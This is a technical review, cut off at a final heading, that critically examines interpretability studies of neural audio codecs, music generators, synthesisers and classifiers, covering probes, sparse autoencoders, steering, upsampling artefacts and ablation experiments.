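### Readable pitch without a pitch channel

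Pitch is decodable from the latents even though it is not localised in particular channels. A probe can add up small contributions from many channels, and when Cosme-Clifford replaced one note of a chord with another, the change in DAC's latent spread over 349 of them. Good pitch probes are therefore consistent with Cosme-Clifford's argument that these encoders obscure the components of a sound.

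Codec tokens, the codebook entries that a codec selects at each time step, show the same contrast. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) compared the tokens of four codecs with the content of recorded speech and, for SpeechTokenizer and BigCodec, also with speaker identity and pitch. To measure content, they used HuBERT, a speech transformer, to sort moments of speech into 100 types of sound. SpeechTokenizer's first codebook was trained to match HuBERT, and its tokens were closely tied to the type of sound. BigCodec has one codebook and no such training, and the most common type of sound for a given token accounted for only 8% of that token's uses on average. Speaker identity was barely visible in SpeechTokenizer's first codebook but formed clear clusters in its fourth.

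Pitch was the hardest of the three to find. Sadok and colleagues plotted tokens that occurred with one particular vowel by similarity and found almost no order by pitch. The pitch of the speech behind a single token typically varied by about 40 Hz. Yet a transformer trained on whole sequences of tokens estimated pitch with an average error of 6.5 for SpeechTokenizer and 7.0 for BigCodec, compared with 4.6 from a mel spectrogram (all presumably in hertz). BigCodec produces only one token per time step, so the transformer probably gets the pitch by combining neighbouring tokens.

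SAE features do not guarantee localisation either. Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs with 6,144 features on two speech transformers, HuBERT and Whisper, and ranked the features by how well they separated classes such as male and female voices. For tasks with two classes, the top 10 to 150 features captured most of the relevant information. But erasing that information completely required removing about 2,000 features, because many others carried copies of it. An equivalent test for EnCodec would remove the features with the largest pitch weights, train a new probe on the rest and measure how far its accuracy fell.

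### Accent and bitrate

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) averaged each codec's quantised latent over a recording of up to 30 seconds and trained a classifier on this average to tell American from British accents. They trained a second classifier on top-k SAE features of the same average. Their interpretability score is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's, where F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 100. The score measures how well a few active features preserve the accent information, but it does not test whether a person could make sense of any one feature.

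The table gives the results for EnCodec at three bitrates. The last two columns summarise eight SAE settings, which combine four sizes with two levels of sparsity.

| Bitrate (kbps) | F1 from the latent | Average interpretability score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 81.1 | −5.9 | −9.7 to −2.5 |
| 6 | 80.2 | −13.5 | −20.4 to −6.8 |
| 12 | 80.2 | −14.6 | −23.2 to −8.1 |

The latents contain about the same amount of accent information at every bitrate, but sparse features preserve it best at 1.5 kbps. The preservation score falls from 1.5 to 6 kbps in all eight settings. From 6 to 12 kbps, it falls in six and rises in two, so there is no clear trend beyond 6 kbps.

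The quantiser is probably the cause. The 24 kHz EnCodec is a single model that changes bitrate by using more or fewer codebooks, so the encoder is the same in all three rows. Each latent vector is a sum of two codebook entries at 1.5 kbps, eight at 6 kbps and 16 at 12 kbps. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that accent is easier to separate with fewer codebooks.

The comparison between codecs is less convincing, because DAC's advantage may simply come from having more active features. DAC had the best score in 13 of 16 settings, and EnCodec generally did badly. But the number of active features was proportional to the number of channels, so at the sparsest setting DAC had 52 and EnCodec had seven.

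Wang and colleagues also separated which SAE features were active from how strongly they were activated. For EnCodec at 6 kbps, using only which features were active gave an F1 score of 41.1 with the smallest and sparsest SAE. A classifier that always predicted "American" would score the same, because 70% of the test recordings are American. For DAC, a sorted list of activation strengths, without the features they belonged to, gave 74.7. Such a list seems unlikely to describe an accent, but it could easily reflect background noise or recording level. The recordings come from 11 datasets, so if the accents are unevenly spread among them, the classifier may partly be detecting the dataset.

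In a follow-up under the same main title, Wang and colleagues edited speech by changing 30 features associated with each of two groups of speakers. In all five codecs tested, editing women's voices to sound male lowered a classifier's probability of "female" from about 95% to almost zero. The reverse edit was weaker in DAC and EnCodec, and editing young speakers to sound older failed in EnCodec. The edits also generally increased speech-recognition errors and lowered predicted sound quality, so the features encoded more than the intended trait.

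Editing random features had a smaller effect than editing the selected ones, though this control was run on only one of the five codecs, Mimi. The comparison favours the selected features because the method changes a feature only when it is active, and the selection procedure prefers features that are active often. Random features that are active equally often would be a fairer control.

### Features of the network or of the fit?

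An SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Aparin and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same HuBERT activations with different random seeds. They counted two features as a match if both were active in more than half of the moments when either was. The table shows the percentage of the 6,144 features that had a match.

| HuBERT layer | Speech | Sound effects | Music |
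|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

Their headline figure, that over half the features recur, holds for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10. Almost none recur in layer 1, the closest of these to the raw sound. This may be partly because many layer 1 features were rarely active or still changing, since only 25% matched even between a halfway checkpoint and the finished SAE.

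SAEs trained on language models are similarly unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of the features in a large SAE on Llama 3 8B recurred across random seeds. They matched features by weights instead of activity, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the HuBERT numbers. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than top-k ones, which is encouraging for Paek and colleagues' method, but Paek and colleagues did not report a second seed for any codec.

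SAE features that don't recur across training runs can still reflect structure in the network. Two SAEs can describe the same information with different features, just as two maps of a city can use differently rotated grids. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Features that almost never recurred had little effect individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. That region is a property of the activations, although the individual features an SAE learns within it depend on the seed.

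Even if a feature recurs across SAEs, training the network may not have produced it. Sound has its own structure, so SAEs fitted to an untrained encoder might also agree with one another. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features from random language models often scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained ones. Training the SAE may also add little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs with parts kept at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

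The HuBERT percentages therefore don't measure the share of features that belong to the network. Estimating that share would require training several SAEs on the trained encoder and several on untrained copies. Features that recur across the trained encoder's SAEs but have no match in the untrained copies' SAEs would be the best candidates for learned features.

### Steering MusicGen

The best listening evidence for SAE features comes from MusicGen, a transformer, rather than from a codec. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained top-k SAEs on MusicGen's activations and found features that responded to taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. These are closer to musical categories than the pitch and loudness that Paek and colleagues looked for in codecs.

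To test a feature, they added its direction while MusicGen generated a "simple melody", then used CLAP embeddings to measure whether the result had moved closer to the recordings that activated the feature most. It had for 15–35% of features, depending on the layer and the SAE. By comparison, a random edit might move the music closer about half the time. Steering at full strength seems to have pushed most outputs away from their targets.

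For the listening test, Singh and colleagues drew on the 50 features that had steered best. Ten listeners each heard ten sets of clips and picked the clip in each set that best matched an example of the target. They chose the steered clip 66 times out of 100, the unsteered clip 17 times, and a clip steered by the same amount in a random direction 17 times. Some SAE features can therefore change the music in the intended way, but the test did not measure how well a typical feature does so.

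Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, look for relations between features instead of judging each one separately. They trained linked SAEs on the music transformers MuQ and MusicFM, using copies of the same music shifted by a semitone. They traced which feature replaced which after each shift and found rings of 12 features that correspond to the 12 major chords and the 12 minor chords. Neither transformer is a codec, so Lin and Xia could not hear what moving around a ring does to the music. If a codec's latents contained a similar ring, a researcher could replace each active feature with the next one and check whether the decoded chord rose by a semitone.

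## Pitch, tempo and brightness in the RAVE and EnCodec decoders

The decoder turns a codec's latent, including any edits to it, into the sound a listener hears. A convolutional decoder resembles an encoder run in reverse, and the one in the music synthesiser RAVE has been studied layer by layer in unusual detail. The results are only indirect evidence about encoders, because the decoder gets its information about the input sound from the latent but may rearrange it.

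*RAVE* (Caillon and Esling, 2021) describes a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range of likely values for each latent number instead of a single value. *Streamable Neural Audio Synthesis With Non-Causal Convolutions* (2022) summarises the design as a strided convolutional encoder and a decoder of transposed convolutions, which raise the sampling rate step by step. In the first of two training stages, the encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the spectrum of the input. In the second, the encoder is frozen, which fixes the latent representation, and the decoder continues to train against a second network. That network learns to distinguish the decoder's output from real recordings, and the decoder learns to make its output harder to distinguish.

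### Three models and four sets of sounds

McCallum and Grierson trained three RAVE models with identical architectures, one on strings, one on drums and one on the separated vocals of a single pop singer. They played all three kinds of music to each model, along with a synthetic set of sine tones between 80 and 800 Hz and pulse trains between 60 and 180 beats per minute. They recorded the output of 28 convolutions, roughly 10,000 channels per model, after the nonlinearity and before the residual addition. The labels were pitch, tempo, spectral centroid (brightness) and spectral bandwidth, which is the spread of energy around the centroid. For each property, they used 500 sounds from each suitable set. Drums had no pitch labels, and the synthetic sounds had no centroid or bandwidth labels.

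The study uses three measures. Encoding strength is the average absolute rank correlation between single units and the property. Prevalence is the percentage of units whose correlation exceeds the 95th percentile for shuffled labels. The third measure is the R² of a probe trained on a whole layer, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. McCallum and Grierson trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one, and tested both on sounds left out of training.

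| Property | Sounds | Encoding strength | Prevalence | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Synthetic | 0.45 | 82% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pitch | Natural | 0.20 | 56% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Tempo | Synthetic | 0.76 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Tempo | Natural | 0.20 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Centroid | Natural | 0.31 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Bandwidth | Natural | 0.27 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

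For natural audio, encoding strength averaged 0.25 and nonlinear R² averaged 0.56 across the four properties. The prevalence figures are less impressive than they sound because they include weak relationships. The threshold is a correlation of about 0.09, so a unit can pass it when the property accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's ranks.

### From synthetic to natural sounds

Synthetic sounds scored higher than natural ones at every layer of every model. This difference could occur even if the decoder responds to pitch in the same way in real music. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of a pitch term and a term for everything else. With sine tones, the second term is constant and the activation's correlation with pitch is 1. If the second term has 24 times the variance of the pitch term in real recordings, the correlation falls to 0.2, although the unit's response to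 pitch is the same. Errors in the labels lower it further. For instance, the pitch estimator returns one pitch at a time, but some of the string recordings are of ensembles.

McCallum and Grierson infer from the near-perfect linear probes that RAVE has learned nearly linear representations of pitch and tempo. The synthetic sounds are too simple to support that inference. A layer has hundreds of channels, and if each responds smoothly but differently to frequency, a weighted sum of them can probably approximate the pitch of a sine tone very well, even if the network's own weights are random. The probe might equally be detecting brightness, since brightness and pitch rise together in sine tones.

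Pulse trains have a similar problem. At 180 beats per minute there are three times as many pulses per second as at 60. If the analysis averages each channel over time, the average for any channel that reacts to pulses will follow tempo almost perfectly, because it includes more reactions at faster tempos. That average would not distinguish a fast tempo from a slower one with more notes per beat. A better test would vary the number of notes per beat independently of the tempo.

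The pulse count may also explain why tempo scored higher than pitch on synthetic sounds. The count rises steadily with tempo, which produces a high rank correlation, whereas a channel tuned to one pitch scores low. The linear probes, which can combine such channels, recovered both properties almost perfectly. On natural audio, the two properties had the same encoding strength. McCallum and Grierson attribute tempo's steeper fall to the irregular timing of real performances, and they caution against using scores on synthetic sounds as a guide to realistic use.

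### Single units and whole layers

An average correlation of 0.20 corresponds to about 4% of the variance, while the nonlinear probes explained 38% of the variance in pitch and 76% in brightness. As with the codec latents, a probe can combine many weak signals. The nonlinear probes also scored 0.15 higher than the linear ones on average, so no weighted sum can extract some of the information in RAVE.

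In natural audio, 73% of units passed the threshold for at least three of the four properties. McCallum and Grierson conclude that the decoder mixes properties within units instead of representing each in separate units. Part of this overlap probably comes from the low threshold and from correlations between the properties in the recordings. If brightness and bandwidth correlate at 0.5 across a set of recordings, a unit that follows only brightness, with a correlation of 0.4, will correlate with bandwidth at about 0.2, more than twice the threshold. Testing with sounds whose properties vary independently would show how many units really respond to several.

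### Peaks in the middle layers

McCallum and Grierson summarised how each measure changes with depth by fitting a curve β₀ + β₁d + β₂d², where d runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. If β₂ is negative, the curve bulges upwards, and its midpoint lies |β₂|/4 above a straight line between its ends. For the nonlinear probes, β₂ was negative for all four properties, with medians from −0.29 for the centroid to −0.65 for tempo. The median for tempo puts the fitted R² in the middle of the decoder about 0.16 above the straight line.

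Single units showed the opposite pattern for pitch, centroid and bandwidth, with the highest average correlations near the two ends. The dip between them was only about 0.03 for pitch and 0.11 for bandwidth. The correlations for tempo followed no clear curve.

McCallum and Grierson suggest that the middle layers spread information over many units and the late layers concentrate it in fewer, stronger ones. The prevalence results offer little support for this, because the share of units that followed bandwidth was also higher at both ends of the decoder than in the middle. The decoder's design could produce part of the pattern. Decoders of this kind usually have fewer channels in their later layers, so a probe has fewer to combine. The late layers also work at a higher sampling rate, close to the final sound, where a single channel's average activation can follow the energy in a frequency band.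 Probing the same number of randomly chosen channels in each layer would remove the difference in channel count.

### Groups of units that span layers

Units in different layers can work together. McCallum and Grierson divided the decoder into early, middle and late sections. They used k-means clustering, without the labels, to sort each section's units into six groups with similar activations across the sounds. They then compared the best group in each section with the best single layer.

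Only tempo showed a reliable gain in RAVE. Encoding strength was 0.257 in the best groups and 0.233 in the best layers, and prevalence was 91% compared with 85%. The gain in nonlinear R², from 0.49 to 0.50, was not significant. The units in the groups therefore follow tempo a little better individually, but grouping them doesn't make tempo easier to recover. The paper's abstract gives r = 0.65 and r = 0.75 for the gains in encoding strength and prevalence. These values measure how consistently the groups scored higher than the layers, and are not correlations with tempo.

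McCallum and Grierson propose that tempo benefits because it unfolds over time, so layers that work at different timescales each hold part of it. Their comparison with EnCodec counts against this. They ran the same analysis on 13 layers of a pretrained 32 kHz EnCodec decoder, which also has layers at different timescales, and found no gain for tempo. Prevalence rose instead for pitch, centroid and bandwidth, by three to six percentage points.

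Other findings from RAVE held up better in EnCodec. Linear probes on synthetic sounds again reached an R² of at least 0.99, and nonlinear probes on natural audio again did best in the middle layers. Encoding strength on natural audio was also similar, from 0.20 for tempo to 0.33 for the centroid. But the plot for pitch in single units curved the opposite way, peaking in the middle. McCallum and Grierson also describe the advantage of nonlinear probes as similar in EnCodec, but their scores give an average gain of only 0.05, mostly from tempo. EnCodec's decoder seems to encode pitch and brightness more linearly than RAVE's.

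### Did training produce these correlations?

Shuffling the labels rules out chance as an explanation for the probe results, but the decoder's architecture could still explain them without any training. McCallum and Grierson did not report results for an untrained decoder, which would test this. The most informative test would keep the trained encoder and randomize only the decoder's weights, so that the trained and untrained decoders received the same latent. Probing the latent directly would show whether the decoder's layers make pitch easier to predict than it already is from the latent.

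The three training sets give a partial substitute. The table shows the nonlinear R² for pitch, averaged over layers.

| Model trained on | Pitch of string recordings | Pitch of vocals |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Drums | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Vocals | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| General music (EnCodec) | 0.71 | 0.19 |

How well a probe recovered pitch depended far more on the test sounds than on the training sounds. With a model trained only on drums, a probe still recovered half the variance in the pitch of strings, and the model trained on vocals did better on strings than the one trained on strings. Either training on almost any sound is enough to preserve pitch, or the architecture is largely responsible for preserving it.

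Nonlinear R² was somewhat higher on the kind of music a model was trained on. For tempo, it averaged 0.54 on that music and 0.36 on other kinds across the test sets. For the other three properties, it was higher by 0.06 to 0.11. This is the study's best evidence of learning, although the encoder may be responsible, since it was trained on the same music. Encoding strength, however, was slightly higher on the other kinds.

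McCallum and Grierson state that their correlations do not establish what a unit does, and that a unit that seems to follow pitch may instead be following something related to pitch. They propose ablating the groups and layers they identified. A decoder suits this test because its output is sound, so a researcher could ablate a tempo group and measure whether the rhythm changes while pitch and brightness stay the same.

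### Tones from the upsampling layers

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, traced regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum of generated music to the decoder layers that raise the sampling rate. Image researchers already knew the effect as checkerboard artefacts. Researchers have studied this pattern in decoders by comparing trained with untrained networks and by varying both the training and the architecture.

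A transposed convolution with stride k inserts k − 1 zeros after each value and then applies an ordinary filter. With a stride of 2 and filter weights of 1 and 0.8, a constant input of 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 after the zeros are inserted and 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8 after filtering. This output is a constant 0.9 plus an alternation of ±0.1, which is a faint tone at the input's sampling rate that equal filter weights would remove.

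Inserting zeros reverses the encoder's aliasing by copying the layer's spectrum to every multiple of the old sampling rate. Bias terms and nonlinearities such as ReLU usually give hidden layers a non-zero average, which appears as a peak at 0 Hz. Each copy of that peak is a tone, and later layers copy the tones again. The 48 kHz EnCodec decoder has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, so it raises the rate 320-fold from 150 steps per second. The 161 predicted peaks therefore lie at every multiple of 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

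To test whether training affects the peaks, Afchar and colleagues trained the codec DAC four times, twice on one music collection with different random seeds and once on each of two others. The peaks were in the same places in all four models and differed only slightly in height. A logistic regression on the peaks identified more than 99% of the music reconstructed by DAC and EnCodec. It also identified every test track from the versions of the commercial generators Suno and Udio that it was trained on, but only 40% of tracks from another version of Udio, perhaps because that version has a different architecture. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues note in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) that changing a track's speed also defeats such detectors, because it moves every peak.

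The architecture determines the positions of the peaks, but the learned weights also affect their heights, as the example with weights of 1 and 0.8 shows. Afchar and colleagues' conclusion that the artefacts depend solely on architecture is therefore too strong. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, make the same distinction for speech generators, where strides and sampling rates determine the possible frequencies and the learned filters affect how loud each tone is. They also found peaks in a speech generator that predicts short spectra instead of waveform samples. Its decoder starts a new spectrum every four samples at 24 kHz, and one of the peaks is at 6,000 Hz, the frequency expected from that spacing.

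Untrained decoders also produce the tones. Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020), in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, fed white noise to randomly initialised networks and saw the tones as horizontal lines in the spectrograms. Training helps suppress the tones, but in informal listening the researchers could still hear them afterwards, especially in silent passages and with unfamiliar kinds of sound. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, list periodic peaks from upsampling among the recurring signatures of current music generators.

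Changing the architecture removes most of the problem. In *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the transposed convolution with zero insertion followed by a fixed low-pass filter, which blocks the copies before later layers can use them. On synthetic test tones, unwanted components were 21.7 decibels below the harmonics with a randomly initialised transposed convolution and 53.9 decibels below with the replacement.

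## Interventions on music and sound classifiers

McCallum and Grierson's proposal to ablate groups of units would also work on classifiers, where the effect is easier to measure because the output is a label or a set of probabilities rather than a sound. Researchers began with a simpler intervention, changing the recording instead of the network. If a change that wouldn't matter to any listener alters the label, the classifier depends on something other than the music.

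*The “Horse” Inside* (Sturm, 2016) compares music classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. A classifier can similarly score well on a benchmark by using cues unrelated to the musical concept it is supposed to recognize.

### Genre from inaudible sound

Many researchers, including Gautam and the team of Pons and Serra, have measured genre recognition on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 clips in ten genres. Sturm's *The GTZAN dataset* (2013) documents faults in the collection, including repeated, mislabelled and distorted clips.

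In *Analysing Scattering-based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar asked why one family of classifiers did so well on this dataset. These classifiers use the scattering transform, which resembles a convolutional network with fixed filters. One bank of filters splits the sound by frequency, and later banks measure how the energy in each band fluctuates. A support vector machine (SVM) then predicts the genre. Only the SVM learns from data, so the results are indirect evidence about trained convolutional networks. The same experiment would work on those networks.

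Of the 85 first-order features, 12 come from bands centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. The researchers tested whether the classifiers relied on them:

1. They split the clips in two ways. The random split put 75% of each genre in the training set. The fault-filtered split left out 70 repeated or distorted clips and kept each artist on one side of the split.
2. They trained a decision tree on the 12 inaudible features alone. It reached 60.4% accuracy with the random split and 22.5% with the fault-filtered one, where guessing gives 10%.
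3. They passed the test clips through a filter that weakens everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, and could hear no difference.
4. They gave these clips to the SVMs, which had learned from unfiltered recordings.

| Features | Random split | Random split, filtered clips | Fault-filtered split | Fault-filtered split, filtered clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel frequency | 78.0% | 39.2% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
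| First-order scattering | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| Second-order scattering | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Third-order scattering | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

The classifiers clearly respond to inaudible sound, but it is less certain how much genre information they get from it. The filter pushes the inaudible features to values that rarely or never occurred in the SVM's training data, which could disrupt its decisions even if those features carried little information. Zeroing a channel inside a network has the same drawback. The fault-filtered results suggest that the filter had this effect, because the inaudible features alone scored only 22.5% there, yet weakening them lowered the first-order classifier's score by 33 percentage points. Retraining the SVMs on filtered clips would separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input.

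The decision tree avoids this problem, and its fall from 60.4% to 22.5% indicates that most of what it learned from the inaudible bands helped it recognise repeated clips, artists or recording conditions rather than genres. *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (2019) extends this approach into a general procedure for separating such influences, again using GTZAN.

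Networks that never receive the lowest frequencies, such as VGGish, whose mel bands start at 125 Hz, cannot use this cue. But a network tested on a random split of GTZAN can still benefit from artists who appear in both the training and test sets, so genre scores like those for CLAP's deep layers may partly reflect similarities between recordings by the same artist.

Inaudible sound can also carry relevant information. *Unheard but Recognizable* (2026) describes a convolutional network that identified 11 instruments and vocals using only frequencies between 20 and 48 kHz. It was about 82% accurate on a held-out take, where chance was 8.3%. Drums, saxophone and the kanun (a plucked zither) were the easiest to identify, and flute and clarinet the hardest. To check for traces of the recording equipment, the researchers ran the same test on near-silent stretches of the recordings. Accuracy fell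 to about chance, so constant background noise doesn't explain the result. But if different instruments had different microphones, the result could still come from how each microphone colours the sound while somebody plays.

### Tempo, tuning and volume

Other changes are audible but shouldn't affect the label. In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen examined a deep network that had won a 2013 competition in recognising Latin genres, using simple measurements of periodicity. They had earlier built similar systems for ballroom dances and found that slightly stretching or compressing the recordings in time greatly affected performance, although dancers would still recognise a waltz played slightly faster.

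A ballroom classifier can therefore score well by measuring tempo, without recognising the rhythm that distinguishes one dance from another. The same may be true of Pons and Serra's random networks, which did well on a similar dataset. Tempo is unlikely to explain the competition result, however, because tempo and genre were not strongly related in the Latin dataset.

Tuning may be another such cue. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, point out that listeners would assign a song to the same genre if its pitch were slightly higher or lower, so a classifier that changes its answer is using an irrelevant cue. Won, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models*, made such checks part of a standard comparison by testing taggers on recordings with altered tempo, pitch and dynamic range, and with added white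 noise.

Sturm has also analyzed MusiCNN, a convolutional network from Pons and Serra that assigns tags to music. Its tags changed with the source recording and with amplitude alone. Doubling a recording's amplitude raises its level by 6 decibels without changing the notes, instruments or rhythm. On a logarithmic spectrogram, this adds the same constant to every band well above the noise floor. A network can learn to ignore that constant, but ordinary convolution doesn't guarantee that it will. Amplitude could reasonably affect a tag such as "quiet", but not an instrument tag.

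The MusiCNN result makes the loudness-following unit in VGGish harder to dismiss. Changing the volume of recordings would show whether VGGish's labels depend on loudness. If they do, a researcher could raise the volume while holding that unit at its original value and check whether the labels stay the same.

### Reconstructing what a layer keeps

Changing one property at a time tests only the properties that researchers think to change. Feature inversion is more open-ended because it tries to rebuild the input from a layer's activations. If something is missing from the reconstruction, the layer may have discarded it.

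Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018), in *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, applied it to a convolutional network that detects singing. The network takes 1.6 seconds of mel spectrogram and classifies the middle frame as vocal or non-vocal. For each layer, they trained a separate network G to minimise

‖x − G(Φ(x))‖² + ‖Θ(x) − Θ(G(Φ(x)))‖²

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here x is the spectrogram, Φ(x) is the layer's activations, and Θ gives the activations of the detector's last convolutional layer. The first term rewards a reconstruction that matches the input, and the second rewards one to which the detector responds similarly.

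| Layer | Number of values | What the reconstruction contains |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9,200 | – |
| First convolution | 564,096 | Nearly everything |
| Last convolution | 44,352 | Harmonics and approximate timing |
| First fully connected | 256 | Some harmonics and approximate onsets |
| Second fully connected | 64 | Neither harmonics nor onsets |

The number of values in each layer explains much of this pattern. Even the last convolutional layer has almost five times as many values as the input, so it could preserve the spectrogram without learning anything. An untrained detector might give similar reconstructions up to that layer. The large losses occur where the layers shrink. The pooling layer before the first fully connected layer has 4,928 values, and reducing these to 256 raised the reconstruction error by about 15%.

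Reconstructions from the last hidden layer had energy at high frequencies for vocal excerpts and at low frequencies for non-vocal ones. Mishra and colleagues suggest that this layer has learned the decision itself, because the information it preserves depends on the class. But G was trained with squared error, so its output is close to the average of the inputs that could have produced the same activations. If the layer held only the class, G would output the average vocal or non-vocal spectrogram. The high-frequency energy might therefore reflect the songs used to train G rather than the features the detector uses. One could test this by boosting the high frequencies of an instrumental passage and checking whether the detector classifies it as vocal.

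A missing detail is also ambiguous, because the layer may have discarded the harmonics or G may have failed to extract them, just as a weak probe can miss a property that a stronger one would find.

### Adding and subtracting a guitar

Kim and colleagues silenced music-selective units in a convolutional network, but most experiments that change activations inside audio classifiers use transformers. Gautam trained the transformer AST to recognise genres and then probed its layers for instruments, which were not in the genre labels. The probes' F1 scores rose from the early layers to a peak in the middle ones. For guitar, violin and piano, Gautam repeated the test on 100 random samples, each with 250 clips with the instrument and 250 without it.

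Gautam next built a direction for each instrument and added it to the activations or subtracted it. Adding the guitar direction raised the probability of rock-metal, and subtracting it lowered it. The piano direction had no consistent effect on classical, rock-metal or jazz. Gautam had not expected a clear effect, because piano is not strongly tied to one genre. Piano therefore works as a control, because if adding an instrument direction always favoured rock-metal, adding the piano direction should have done so too.

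Adding the guitar direction had more effect on clips from other genres, and subtracting it had more effect on rock-metal clips. This fits the idea that the classifier treats guitar as evidence for rock, but almost any intervention that shifts the rock-metal probability would produce the same pattern. If adding a direction raised the log-odds of rock-metal by 1 for every clip, a clip at 10% would move to 23%, while a clip at 95% would move only to 98%. Measuring the effects in log-odds would show whether the direction affects the two groups differently.

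A harder problem is that the guitar direction resembles the rock-metal direction. Rock recordings usually contain guitars, and guitar recordings may share other qualities with rock, such as distortion. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of guitar also adds 4 units of rock-metal. The probability of rock-metal would then rise even if the network never used guitar to identify a genre. Gautam's conclusion that instrument representations influence genre predictions requires that later layers use guitar as evidence of genre.

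The layer-by-layer results count against the simplest version of this objection. The two directions were most similar in the early layers, but guitar directions from those layers had a negligible effect, and the strongest effect came from directions in later layers. Similarity alone therefore doesn't predict how well steering works. Similarity could still contribute in the later layers, where the activations are closer to the genre decision and even a small rock-metal component might matter.

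One could separate the two explanations by subtracting the part of the guitar direction that points towards rock-metal and steering with the rest. If the effect survived, that would be good evidence that the network uses guitar itself. Its disappearance would be harder to interpret, because even a network that uses guitar as evidence for rock might store part of that evidence along the shared direction. Swapping activations between two recordings of the same song, one with a guitar and one with another instrument playing the guitar part, would avoid this problem.

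### Neurons selected by how rarely they respond

A direction can involve every unit in a layer. Kawamura and colleagues looked for individual neurons in M2D, a transformer that learned from unlabelled audio by predicting masked parts of it. They measured how evenly each neuron's activity was spread over the classes in a dataset. If P(c) is the fraction of clips in class c for which the neuron's activation is positive, and p(c) is P(c) divided by its sum over all classes, the score is

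AAPE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

With ten genres, a neuron that is active for the same fraction of clips in every genre has the maximum score, 2.30. One that is active for 80% of classical clips, 60% of jazz clips and 5% of clips in each other genre scores 1.52. The selection then works as follows:

1. Discard the 5% of neurons that activate least.
2. Keep the 1% with the lowest scores, or 2% for two datasets with about 50 classes each.
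3. From these, select the neurons whose activation probability for a given class is in the top 5%.

The rule always keeps a fixed share of neurons, so it would find "class-specific" neurons in almost any network, including an untrained one. These neurons are also less specific than the name suggests. M2D has 36,864 neurons, so a 1% cut leaves at most 369. Kawamura and colleagues report an average of 70 per genre in GTZAN, or 702 assignments in total, which is about two genres per neuron. For a set of synthesiser notes in nine octaves, the same calculation gives about four octaves per neuron.

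Overlap between datasets is more informative. Kawamura and colleagues selected octave neurons separately on two collections of notes made with different synthesis methods, and many of the same neurons were selected both times. The overlap was greatest for the lowest and highest octaves. It also appeared in a transformer of the same design trained with labels, so the overlap does not depend on training without labels.

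These neurons seem to follow pitch height, although brightness could again explain the result. Each octave class contains all 12 note names, so a test using these classes cannot establish whether the network recognises individual note names such as C.

Some other shared neurons followed sound more closely than meaning. One dataset's neurons for "cough" overlapped more with another dataset's neurons for "dog" than with its neurons for coughing. Neurons for "train" overlapped with those for "wind", perhaps because outdoor recordings of trains often contain wind.

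To test whether the neurons matter, Kawamura and colleagues set their outputs to zero and measured a classifier's accuracy. On GTZAN, they silenced 26 neurons that classical and jazz shared. They report that accuracy improved on country and pop, rather than falling on classical and jazz as it should have if the neurons helped identify those two genres. Silencing 26 random neurons changed nothing. They suggest that the network had misclassified some clips because it relied too heavily on the shared neurons. The neurons clearly affected genre decisions, but not in the way one would expect from their labels. GTZAN has only 100 clips per genre across the whole dataset, so a few clips can noticeably shift a genre's test accuracy.

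The speech result fits the prediction better. Silencing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions and barely changed accuracy on the others. Silencing random neurons had smaller, more scattered effects, though Kawamura and colleagues did not match these neurons to the 22 for activity.

### Naming units from captions

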